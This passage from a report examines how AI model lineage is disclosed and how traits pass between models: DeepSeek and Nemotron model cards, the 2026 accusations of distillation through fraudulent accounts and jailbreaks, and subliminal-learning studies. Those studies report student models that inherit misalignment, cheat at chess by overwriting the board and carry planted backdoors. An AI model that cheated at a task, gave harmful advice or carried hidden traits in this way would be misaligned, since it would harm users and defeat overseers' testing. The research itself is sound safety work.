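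DeepSeek disclosed much less in the model card for V4, which it released on 24 April 2026. Under "model dependencies", DeepSeek (2026) wrote "N/A". The card describes public and licensed data for pretraining, followed by question-and-answer pairs that DeepSeek's research team produced "manually or automatically". A small portion of these pairs may be based on users' input. The pairs produced automatically could include answers from a model, but the card names no model and doesn't mention distillation.

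The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes distillation at length. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then had the V4 student write its own answers and compared the student's probabilities at each token with those of the relevant specialists. The training objective adds up the divergences, giving each specialist a weight w:

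Loss = Σ w × D(student ‖ specialist)

DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models to train a single student model. It used full lists of token probabilities because an estimate based on individual tokens, which needed less computation, often made training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that discarding the probabilities of alternative tokens may do more harm when a developer combines many teachers than when it uses one.

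"N/A" may well be accurate if the dependencies field covers only weights from earlier released models, since DeepSeek describes pretraining V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, but it is wrong if the field also covers teachers. The abbreviation is also ambiguous, because it could mean "none" or "not applicable". It plainly means "not applicable" elsewhere in the card, where DeepSeek enters it for the hardware a customer needs to use V4 over the internet. Google was much clearer about Gemini 3 Pro, stating that it was not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model.

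DeepSeek never offered the specialists as products, so customers would learn little from a list of their names. It would have been enough to state that V4 learned from more than ten in-house models, and whether those models had learned from anyone else's. The second disclosure matters because an in-house teacher may have acquired its behavior from an outside model during its own fine-tuning.

V4 may also have inherited the OpenAI answers that DeepSeek found in V3's data, because DeepSeek built the new pretraining collection on top of the old one. DeepSeek did filter web data to remove "batched auto-generated and templated content", aiming to reduce the risk of model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on model-written text. Such a filter would probably catch a site with thousands of machine-written pages more easily than a single ChatGPT answer pasted into a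 forum.

### Reading one Nemotron card

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* model card covers a language model with 30 billion weights, released in December 2025. NVIDIA describes the model as both "trained from scratch" and "Improved using Qwen". These descriptions are compatible because NVIDIA took no weights from Qwen but trained the model on a great deal of text generated by Qwen models. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B, a model NVIDIA used for several datasets, prescribes "Improved using Qwen" as one of two phrases.

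The rest of the card is far more specific. For each synthetic dataset, NVIDIA names the models it used and usually the source material. These models include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Microsoft's Phi-4 and more than a dozen Qwen models. The table shows five entries. Its descriptions of how Phi-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B were used come from the accompanying technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

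| Dataset | Size on the card | Models named | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages containing code | 427.9 billion tokens | Phi-4 | Removed clutter and kept the code |
| Synthetic English web text | Undisclosed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rewrote existing pages |
| Competition mathematics | 40 billion tokens | DeepSeek-R1 | No details on the card |
| Nemotron-PrismMath | 4.6 billion tokens | Two Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No details on the card |
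| Safety examples | Undisclosed | DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-120b and Mixtral-8x7B | No details on the card |

Readers can reconstruct much of the lineage from these disclosures. If researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 made a systematic error in geometry, a company using Nemotron could look up which datasets might contain that error. It would also know to check PrismMath, because the distilled model's name shows that R1 was its teacher.

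How much each teacher contributed is harder to work out. The card gives sizes for most of the pretraining datasets but marks dozens of other datasets, including the safety examples, as "Undisclosed". The technical report supplies one large missing figure. NVIDIA had Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B rewrite web pages of fairly good quality in five different ways, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, about a sixth of the 13.3 trillion in the whole pretraining collection.

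In the Nemotron 3 Nano card, NVIDIA writes that about 3.5 trillion of 10.6 trillion tokens (33%) are synthetic. This total is misleading because the figures match the column for the previous model, Nemotron Nano 2. Adding up the same categories for Nemotron 3 Nano gives about 5.96 trillion of 13.34 trillion, or 45%. NVIDIA trained the model on 25 trillion tokens in all, so it must have used some text more than once, and the card doesn't show which.

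NVIDIA lists every model under "used for generation", whatever its role. Phi-4 mostly tidied code that people had already written, so Nemotron probably picked up little of its behaviour, much less than it would from a model that wrote complete solutions. A model's role matters most for the safety examples. Three models helped produce them, but a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote the refusals, the harmful requests or both.

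The card also mentions "a generative reward model" that graded Nemotron's answers during reinforcement learning, but doesn't name it. The technical report identifies it as Qwen-3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, whose name suggests it was based on a Qwen3 model. A reward model influences the student model's style without writing any of its training text, so a list of teacher models can easily omit it.

NVIDIA discloses that its audits found some teacher models occasionally wrote answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted "nationalistic narratives". It removed examples that matched certain keywords and patterns, but doesn't name those models or say how many examples it removed. Keyword filters can catch slogans, but they can't catch tactful omissions or traits passed on through subliminal learning.

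Outsiders can check part of this, because NVIDIA published most of the data. But the published version isn't always the one NVIDIA used for training. After training had begun, NVIDIA noticed that its quality filter had let through uninformative translated pages, such as advertisements. It filtered the dataset containing them again before release, removing about 10.6% of the tokens. Nemotron 3 Nano was trained on the version from before this second filtering.

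In the card for a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA (2026) gives the number of examples for many of the later datasets. GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2 produced 2,085,600 examples of scientific reasoning. Two Qwen models wrote 25,992 examples of "identity data", presumably to teach Nemotron who made it. But NVIDIA had also begun to buy more data. Its entry for a set of mathematics problems from a supplier reads "Undisclosed - purchased dataset", and it lists the model for several other outside datasets as "Unknown".

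### The accusations of 2026

NVIDIA mostly named teachers whose weights anyone can download. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese developers of secretly using closed models as teachers. On 12 February, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party a memo alleging that DeepSeek employees had disguised their location with third-party routers and collected ChatGPT's outputs on a large scale. Google warned the same day of campaigns that had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to replicate Gemini's reasoning, and attributed them to private companies.

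Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had gotten access through resellers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Some of the evidence Anthropic described |
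|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched MiniMax's product plans |

Anthropic reported that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, and others had it grade answers against a list of criteria, which would make it a judge like NVIDIA's reward model.

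This evidence is specific, and OpenAI had described similar conduct by DeepSeek. But Anthropic has a commercial interest, and it published a summary rather than the logs, so outsiders can't check its account. The evidence also shows more clearly who sent the prompts than what the developers did with the answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a tenth the size of NVIDIA's scientific reasoning dataset alone. They could still have been valuable if DeepSeek used them for the hardest problems, but the number alone doesn't show that V4 depends on Claude.

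The US government repeated the accusation in stronger terms. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent a memo to federal agencies on 23 April. In it, he accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models. The next day, DeepSeek released V4, with "N/A" under dependencies.

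On 8 September, the NSA (2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it lists which American models each of the six Chinese firms targeted and how the firms disguised their requests. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the agencies dated the distillation campaigns to "at least late 2024" and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The agencies also described developers buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams.

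CyberScoop quotes the advisory's broadest claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. This is much harder to establish than improper access, because it would require knowing how good the models would have been without the American outputs, and traffic records can't show that. DeepSeek's technical report describes much other work on V4, including a new architecture and pretraining.

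China's government rejected the advisory the next day. Chan reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson who described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

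Distillation is common, as the commerce ministry says. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and NVIDIA documents it in detail in its model cards. But Anthropic objected to fake accounts and violations of terms of service. Defending the technique doesn't address these objections, and neither do DeepSeek's statements in *Nature*, which concern an earlier model's pretraining data.

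### What it costs to name a teacher

Providers of closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Anthropic and the US agencies both cite breaches of such terms. Providers have reason to want this rule, since a rival could otherwise cheaply copy a skill that was expensive to develop. But the rule also penalises developers for disclosing which models' outputs they trained on.

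Suppose the terms for Quill, the teacher behind the imaginary FormReader, contained this ban. Quill's owner could use the version and date in FormReader's full statement to search its logs and find the account, then close it and claim damages. If FormReader's developer wrote only that it had used "synthetic data", Quill's owner would have no evidence to start from. The developer might believe that a form reader doesn't compete with a general-purpose model, but a cautious lawyer would probably still advise the vaguer wording.

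The published record is therefore likely to be skewed towards open models. DeepSeek releases V4's weights under the permissive MIT licence, so NVIDIA can name DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a teacher without admitting a breach. Counting the teachers named on model cards could overstate how much developers rely on open models, because some developers may have left closed ones out.

Some developers name the closed models they used. In its 2026 card, NVIDIA lists GPT-5.5 as the generator of one dataset, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 as the generators of another that came from outside the company, and Claude 4 Sonnet as a filter for code. NVIDIA may have had permission from all three providers, but the card doesn't give the terms under which it used their models.

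Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B encourages disclosure by letting developers train on the model's outputs if they display its name. Providers of closed models are unlikely to give direct competitors that permission, but they could allow narrower uses on the same condition. Developers could also name their teacher models in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator. That would protect them from the provider, but customers still wouldn't know which model's mistakes to look for.

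## Experiments on which safety properties carry over

A developer who builds on a tested model may not be able to rely on that model's test results. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that further training can weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. They also found that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its unwanted behaviors, even when the answers show no sign of them. A developer who filters those answers, as NVIDIA did, may still not prevent this.

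### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this hidden transfer in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. The basic experiment has five steps.

1. The researchers give the teacher model a trait, usually with an instruction such as "You love owls".
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, an owl-loving teacher received 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and continued with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
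3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

In the main experiment, teacher and student were both GPT-4.1. *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that students trained on the teacher's numbers named its favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. When the teacher had no favourite, students named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't create the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

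The researchers then used a teacher that gave harmful answers. They removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still became harmful. When a user had had enough of their husband, a student advised, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep," which Live Science used as the title of its article.

Transfer largely failed when teacher and student had different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The signal seems to depend on quirks of one particular set of weights, since any model could have learned the preference if the numbers had contained a general code for owls.

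### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Teacher and student start from the same weights. Acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by some amount, Δ. The student then takes one small training step to make its outputs match the teacher's on unrelated inputs. Let J be the table of how much each of those outputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs have moved by about JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to

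Jᵀ J Δ

Multiplying this step by Δ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ Jᵀ J Δ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's shift, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, its shift points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest. The student's step then strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

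Suppose a model's output is its first weight plus twice its second. The trait raises the teacher's first weight by 3 and lowers its second by 1, so the output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. The student's only training signal is that its output is 1 too low, so training raises its two weights in the proportion 1 to 2. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the overlap with the teacher's shift is still positive (3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1). If the trait had changed the weights by 2 and −1 instead, the output would have stayed the same and the student would have learned nothing.

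The proof doesn't apply when the student and teacher have different base models. In that case, their outputs differ mostly for reasons unrelated to the trait, and training the student to remove those differences changes its weights in ways unrelated to the trait.

The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The researchers trained the teacher on digits. They then trained the student, from the same starting weights, only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

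Without training on any digits, the student recognised an average of 55% of them over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. On a typical step, the direction that copied the teacher was almost unrelated to the direction that improved digit recognition, with a cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the overlap was positive on 78% of steps, and its effect accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the three outputs just as well as before.

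Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derived a similar result by following the student's answers rather than its weights. They found that the number of extra outputs limits how much of the teacher's skill passes to the student.

Even when student and teacher start from the same weights, transfer depends on which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students only on its outputs for handwritten digits. Students with a small, narrow design made the mistake about 41% as often as their teachers. Students with a convolutional design, which kept the two tasks separate, almost never made it.

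For language models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more concrete explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's number lists. When they cancelled the vector while the teacher wrote those lists, students acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling the learned vector in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour. The vectors also seem specific to each model. Adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, whereas each model's vectors generally helped it predict its own.

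### How much ancestry two models need to share

Two models can have the same starting weights, the same training data or only the same design. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated these possibilities using small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They measured the share of cases in which a student became more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal than every comparable student of a neutral teacher. By chance, that share would rarely exceed about 6%.

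| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
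| OLMo: training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer did not require the teacher and student to share any one particular property, but it was far stronger when they shared the whole model. A developer whose teacher comes from another company can expect much less of this kind of transfer, though not zero. The percentages come from a search over many training settings on models thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2.5, so they don't show how often transfer happens in products.

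Ordinary text can also pass a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues describe experiments on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and filters removed every answer that referred to the country. Students from other families still acquired the preference. Follow-up work found faint traces of it in the filtered answers, and human readers and AI judges could often detect them. Most real distillation data is ordinary text like this, so choosing a teacher from another family gives less protection than the owl experiment suggests.

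### Why replications disagree

Later researchers found the effect in some models and training set-ups but not in others. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new training tasks, using neutral teachers as controls. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none when the trait was the more complex belief that "AI is superior to humans".

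The sharpest dispute was about adapters. In June 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reported that transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when researchers fine-tuned the whole model. Feng and colleagues corrected this in November. The earlier experiments had used the same learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights) for adapters of every size, but small adapters need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, transfer was strongest with the smallest adapters.

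After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, fully fine-tuned students also acquired the preference strongly. Adding new lists was much more effective than repeating a small set many times. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) explains that independent data reduces the random error in what the student learns, but further training on the same sample can't average it out.

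Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how much transfer is possible, not how much a typical developer should expect. Even so, the same data can be nearly harmless with one training method and harmful with another. A model card that lists only "fine-tuned on synthetic data" omits both the method and the number of examples.

A test can also miss an inherited trait if it uses a different system prompt from the one used in training. In one experiment from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a Qwen model learned from a wolf-loving teacher model under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt.

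### From favourite animals to cheating

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the traits they tested were simple, and one of them, a favourite animal, is also harmless. Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, therefore tried to transfer skills and bad behaviour between copies of the same model.

Researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, had it answer unrelated questions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. Students trained on the remaining answers improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for their teacher. In the first version of the experiment, a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions stayed at 26.6%.

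To test bad conduct, the researchers used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher tried to cheat in every game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait. The researchers also transferred part of a planted backdoor.

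The researchers trained these students on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position, not just on the finished lists. Tang and colleagues likewise found that transfer was more consistent, and needed less training, when students learned from a teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek's V4 also learned from full probabilities, and V4 and its specialist teachers probably started from the same pretrained weights, which can also strengthen transfer. The specialists may have had no unwanted behaviors to pass on, but these conditions are a good reason for DeepSeek to disclose how it trained and tested them.

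Harmful answers and unsafe actions can also pass from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a misaligned teacher, and 29.55% of the students' answers were misaligned. Limiting how far training could move the students toward misalignment cut the figure to 6.45%, but this method requires knowing which trait to guard against. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student agents acquired a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even after keyword filters had removed explicit references to that action.

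A student model may acquire a trait that differs somewhat from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found consistent clusters of related ones, so testers should check for a teacher's known flaw and for closely related flaws.

Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the nonprofit FAR.AI who reviewed the original study for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. Those companies often train new models on the outputs of their own earlier ones, which are the most likely to share a base with the new models.

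### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can also lose a safety property that its parent had. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites 2024 studies in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning on general-purpose instructions. It also found that safety evaluations became less consistent after fine-tuning, so a single good result is less reassuring.

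Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals in some cases but not others. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a model kept its refusals after fine-tuning on ordinary safe instructions but lost some of them after training on other harmless data. A developer therefore can't conclude that refusals have survived just because the training data contained no harmful examples.

Measuring such a loss requires knowing where a model came from, because only a comparison with its base can separate a decline from a weakness that was already there. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies publicly available fine-tuned models in two families, nine models around Llama 3.2 1B and five around Qwen3 1.7B, each with a matching instruction-tuned base for comparison. The sample includes models that their developers made unsafe on purpose, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning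 weakens safety.

### What reasoning distillation did to safety

DeepSeek's R1-Distill models allow the same kind of comparison, since their teacher and base models are known. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six of them with the models they started from. On average, the distilled models were 2.17% less accurate at identifying risky content, and two measures of refusal fell by 1.29% and 4.93%. A developer who quoted the base models' results would have slightly overstated the distilled models' safety. The results come from one set of Chinese-language tests, and individual models could have declined by more or less than the average.

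The decline was also reversible. After additional safety training, the distilled models identified risky content correctly 83.12% of the time, compared with 76.17% for the original base models. A customer who knew only that a model descended from R1 and Qwen could not tell whether it would score above or below its base model.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that still produced harmful responses after being fine-tuned on safe responses from a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. It attributes this to five risky patterns in the reasoning that came before the teacher's answers, such as a lack of safety awareness. Removing every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data. A developer who checks only a teacher's final answers could miss the reasoning that makes the student model unsafe.

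The teacher can also affect how a student decides to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, the first sentence of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning largely determined whether it refused. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same teacher but a different base, behaved similarly. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that a model's cognitive biases depend more on its base than on its fine-tuning data, but the two studies measured different things. R1's answers taught the students how to reason before answering, and that reasoning determines whether they refuse. Biases in judging treatments or prices may come from pretraining, whose effects distillation mostly leaves in place. A tester can't assume that a model's behavior comes entirely from its base or entirely from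 its teacher.

### Properties that are harder to lose

Some safeguards are built into the base model. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. The likely reason is that refusal training only teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has. Fine-tuning may weaken the refusal, but fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as invoices, can't teach the model facts about pathogens that it never learned.

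For this kind of safeguard, the parent's test results should be a better guide to its descendants. The developer would still need to check what later training added, since the model could learn from new documents what the filter had kept out.

A teacher model might also restore filtered knowledge, even through unrelated text. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary task that no model could have encountered in pretraining. The student's training text contained only lists of words and answers to everyday questions, with digits and task-related words removed. The student's predictions still explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This happened only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. When it trained on text alone, it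 learned the right answer format but explained none of the variation. Partly learning a numerical function falls far short of recovering filtered knowledge of weapons, but a developer relying on a filtered base model should know what its teacher model had learned.

### What a tester needs to know

Suppose an outside tester has a week to examine FormReader, the imaginary assistant built from Alder and trained on Quill's answers. The tester should ask for four things.

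| Fact | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact base, including whether it had already had safety training | Run the same tests on the base and on FormReader, and look up the base's known flaws |
| The exact teacher, and the teacher's own base | Test for the teacher's flaws, and look harder if teacher and student share a base |
| What FormReader learned from: final answers, written reasoning or probabilities | Decide whether checking the final answers is enough |
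| The extent of further training: method, number of different examples, and any standing instructions | Judge how much could have changed, and repeat the tests with the instructions used in training |

If Quill came from an unrelated family, the tester might concentrate on mistakes visible in the text, such as misread totals. If Quill was itself a fine-tuned version of Alder, which its name alone wouldn't reveal, the two would share a base. The company also used full fine-tuning, and FormReader's 400,000 training answers are close to the scale at which Feng and colleagues saw strong transfer with that method.

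Disclosure is still necessary when the finished model is tested thoroughly, because no tester can check for everything. A tester who had only the chess students' training data, a collection of number lists, would have no reason to check whether the students cheat at chess, while one who knew how their teacher behaved would check that first. Cloud and colleagues similarly write that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour.

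A complete lineage also cannot replace the test. Even someone who knew the teacher, the shared base and the number of lists could not have calculated in advance that the students would try to cheat in 58.3% of games rather than 5% or 95%.

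## Hugging Face: tracing a flaw from a model to its descendants

When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used model, the model's owner needs to find the other models built from it. For models that anyone can download, the main public record of these links is the family tree on Hugging Face. The tree depends largely on developers naming their source model in an optional field, `base_model`, which many leave empty.

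### How one field produces a family tree

A developer who builds on Alder, the imaginary language model behind FormReader, can name it in the `base_model` field of the new model's card. The site then shows Alder on the new model's page and lets visitors search for everything derived from Alder. Hugging Face says its software infers which of four relations applies (fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized copy), but the developer can also set the relation by hand. Each developer names only the model they built on directly, and the site joins these links into a tree of related models.

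*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, whose family tree contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's base model has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own, and one has far more than the other.

Many software libraries fill in the field automatically when a developer uploads a model. An adapter can't run without its base, so its configuration file often names the base even if the card doesn't. Hugging Face's staff also propose missing entries. In *add base model metadata*, an employee who posts as davanstrien proposed an entry for another organisation's model "to expose links between the models and create a nice model tree", and the organisation accepted it. The owners of a second model accepted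 a similar proposal in *Add base_model metadata*. A third proposal, by the employee nielsr in *Add metadata and improve model card*, was still waiting for approval in July 2026.

Some developers use the field for components it wasn't designed for. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B as a "merge" whose parents include the vision encoder SigLIP2 and the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nobody can average the weights of two such different networks, so NVIDIA presumably connected them, as FormReader's developer connected Heron and Alder. The label is wrong, but the link still lets anyone tracing a flaw in SigLIP2 find Eagle2.5.

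### How much of the tree is missing

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of the about 1.5 million models then on Hugging Face named a parent. The share had barely changed by 3 February 2026, when Wei and colleagues checked several fields and found a usable link to a parent for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29%. After they removed faulty links, the network included 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized copies and 14,455 merges.

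Some of the unlinked models may have been trained from random weights and so have no parent to declare. Neither study shows how many, so the 71% figure can't be read as the share of developers who hide their sources. But the gaps extend to popular models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. They paid trained annotators to record details such as what each model was derived from, because Hugging Face's own records often lacked them.

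Links can also break after a developer has declared them. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 source models they identified no longer existed on the site. One deleted copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 left 3,038 broken references.

### What gets lost from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parents and children and found a change in 14.98% of cases. About 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires developers to pass on its terms and restricts some uses. When developers replaced it, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

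This affects tracing as well as copyright, because a developer who replaces Meta's licence with MIT may also leave out the base model's name, which Meta's terms require them to include.

The documented part of the tree seems to give a fair idea of how common licence conflicts are, but not of their total number. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* used software to predict missing licences, which raised the number of traceable licence chains from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of incompatible patterns rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. However, a predicted licence is only a guess about what the developer would have entered and gives nobody any legal rights.

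Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card is fine if it links to an ancestor's card that is good. But a warning on Alder's card about a flaw such as poor arithmetic could easily disappear from its descendants' cards, and if the link is missing too, users can't find the warning.

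### Recovering undeclared links

The simplest way to find a model's undeclared parent is to read the rest of its card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models with known parents, after removing the machine-readable fields from their cards. When a program listed the model names in the remaining text in order of appearance, the first was the correct parent in 54.2% of cases. A more complex method, trained on the network of known links between models, ranked the correct parent first in 44.2%. The program would probably do worse on models with no declared parent, because developers who skip the field may not mention the parent in the text either.

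Horwitz and colleagues instead compared the models' weights. They measured the distance between two models by subtracting each weight in one from the matching weight in the other, squaring the differences and adding them up:

D = Σ (a − b)²

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a small distance suggests that two models are related. As with the tests on Pangu, the direction of descent remains unclear, so Horwitz and colleagues added rules based on patterns in more than 400,000 documented links:

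- The parent is the model with the earlier upload date. This was true of 99.73% of documented pairs.
- Quantized copies and exact duplicates have no children. Among quantized copies, 99.41% had none.
- If the models closest in weights are also closest in upload time, they probably form a chain of snapshots from one training run, each leading to the next. Otherwise, they are more likely to be siblings that a developer trained from one parent with different settings.

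Using these rules, the researchers identified the right parent for 79% of models in a Qwen2.5 family, 80% in a Llama 3.2 family and 85% in a Stable Diffusion 2 family. An earlier method that also used weights scored 33%, 19% and 51%. The new method can be fast, because comparing a sample of about 100 neurons per model works nearly as well as comparing everything. But it needs public weights, relies on model cards where possible to identify the parents of merged models, and doesn't handle distillation.

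How much the remaining errors matter depends on where the flaw began. If it began in Alder, a search for everything built on Alder will still find a model that the method has attached to its sibling instead of its parent, since both models descend from Alder. If the flaw first appeared in a popular fine-tune of Alder, the same error could cause a model to be wrongly counted as a descendant of that fine-tune.

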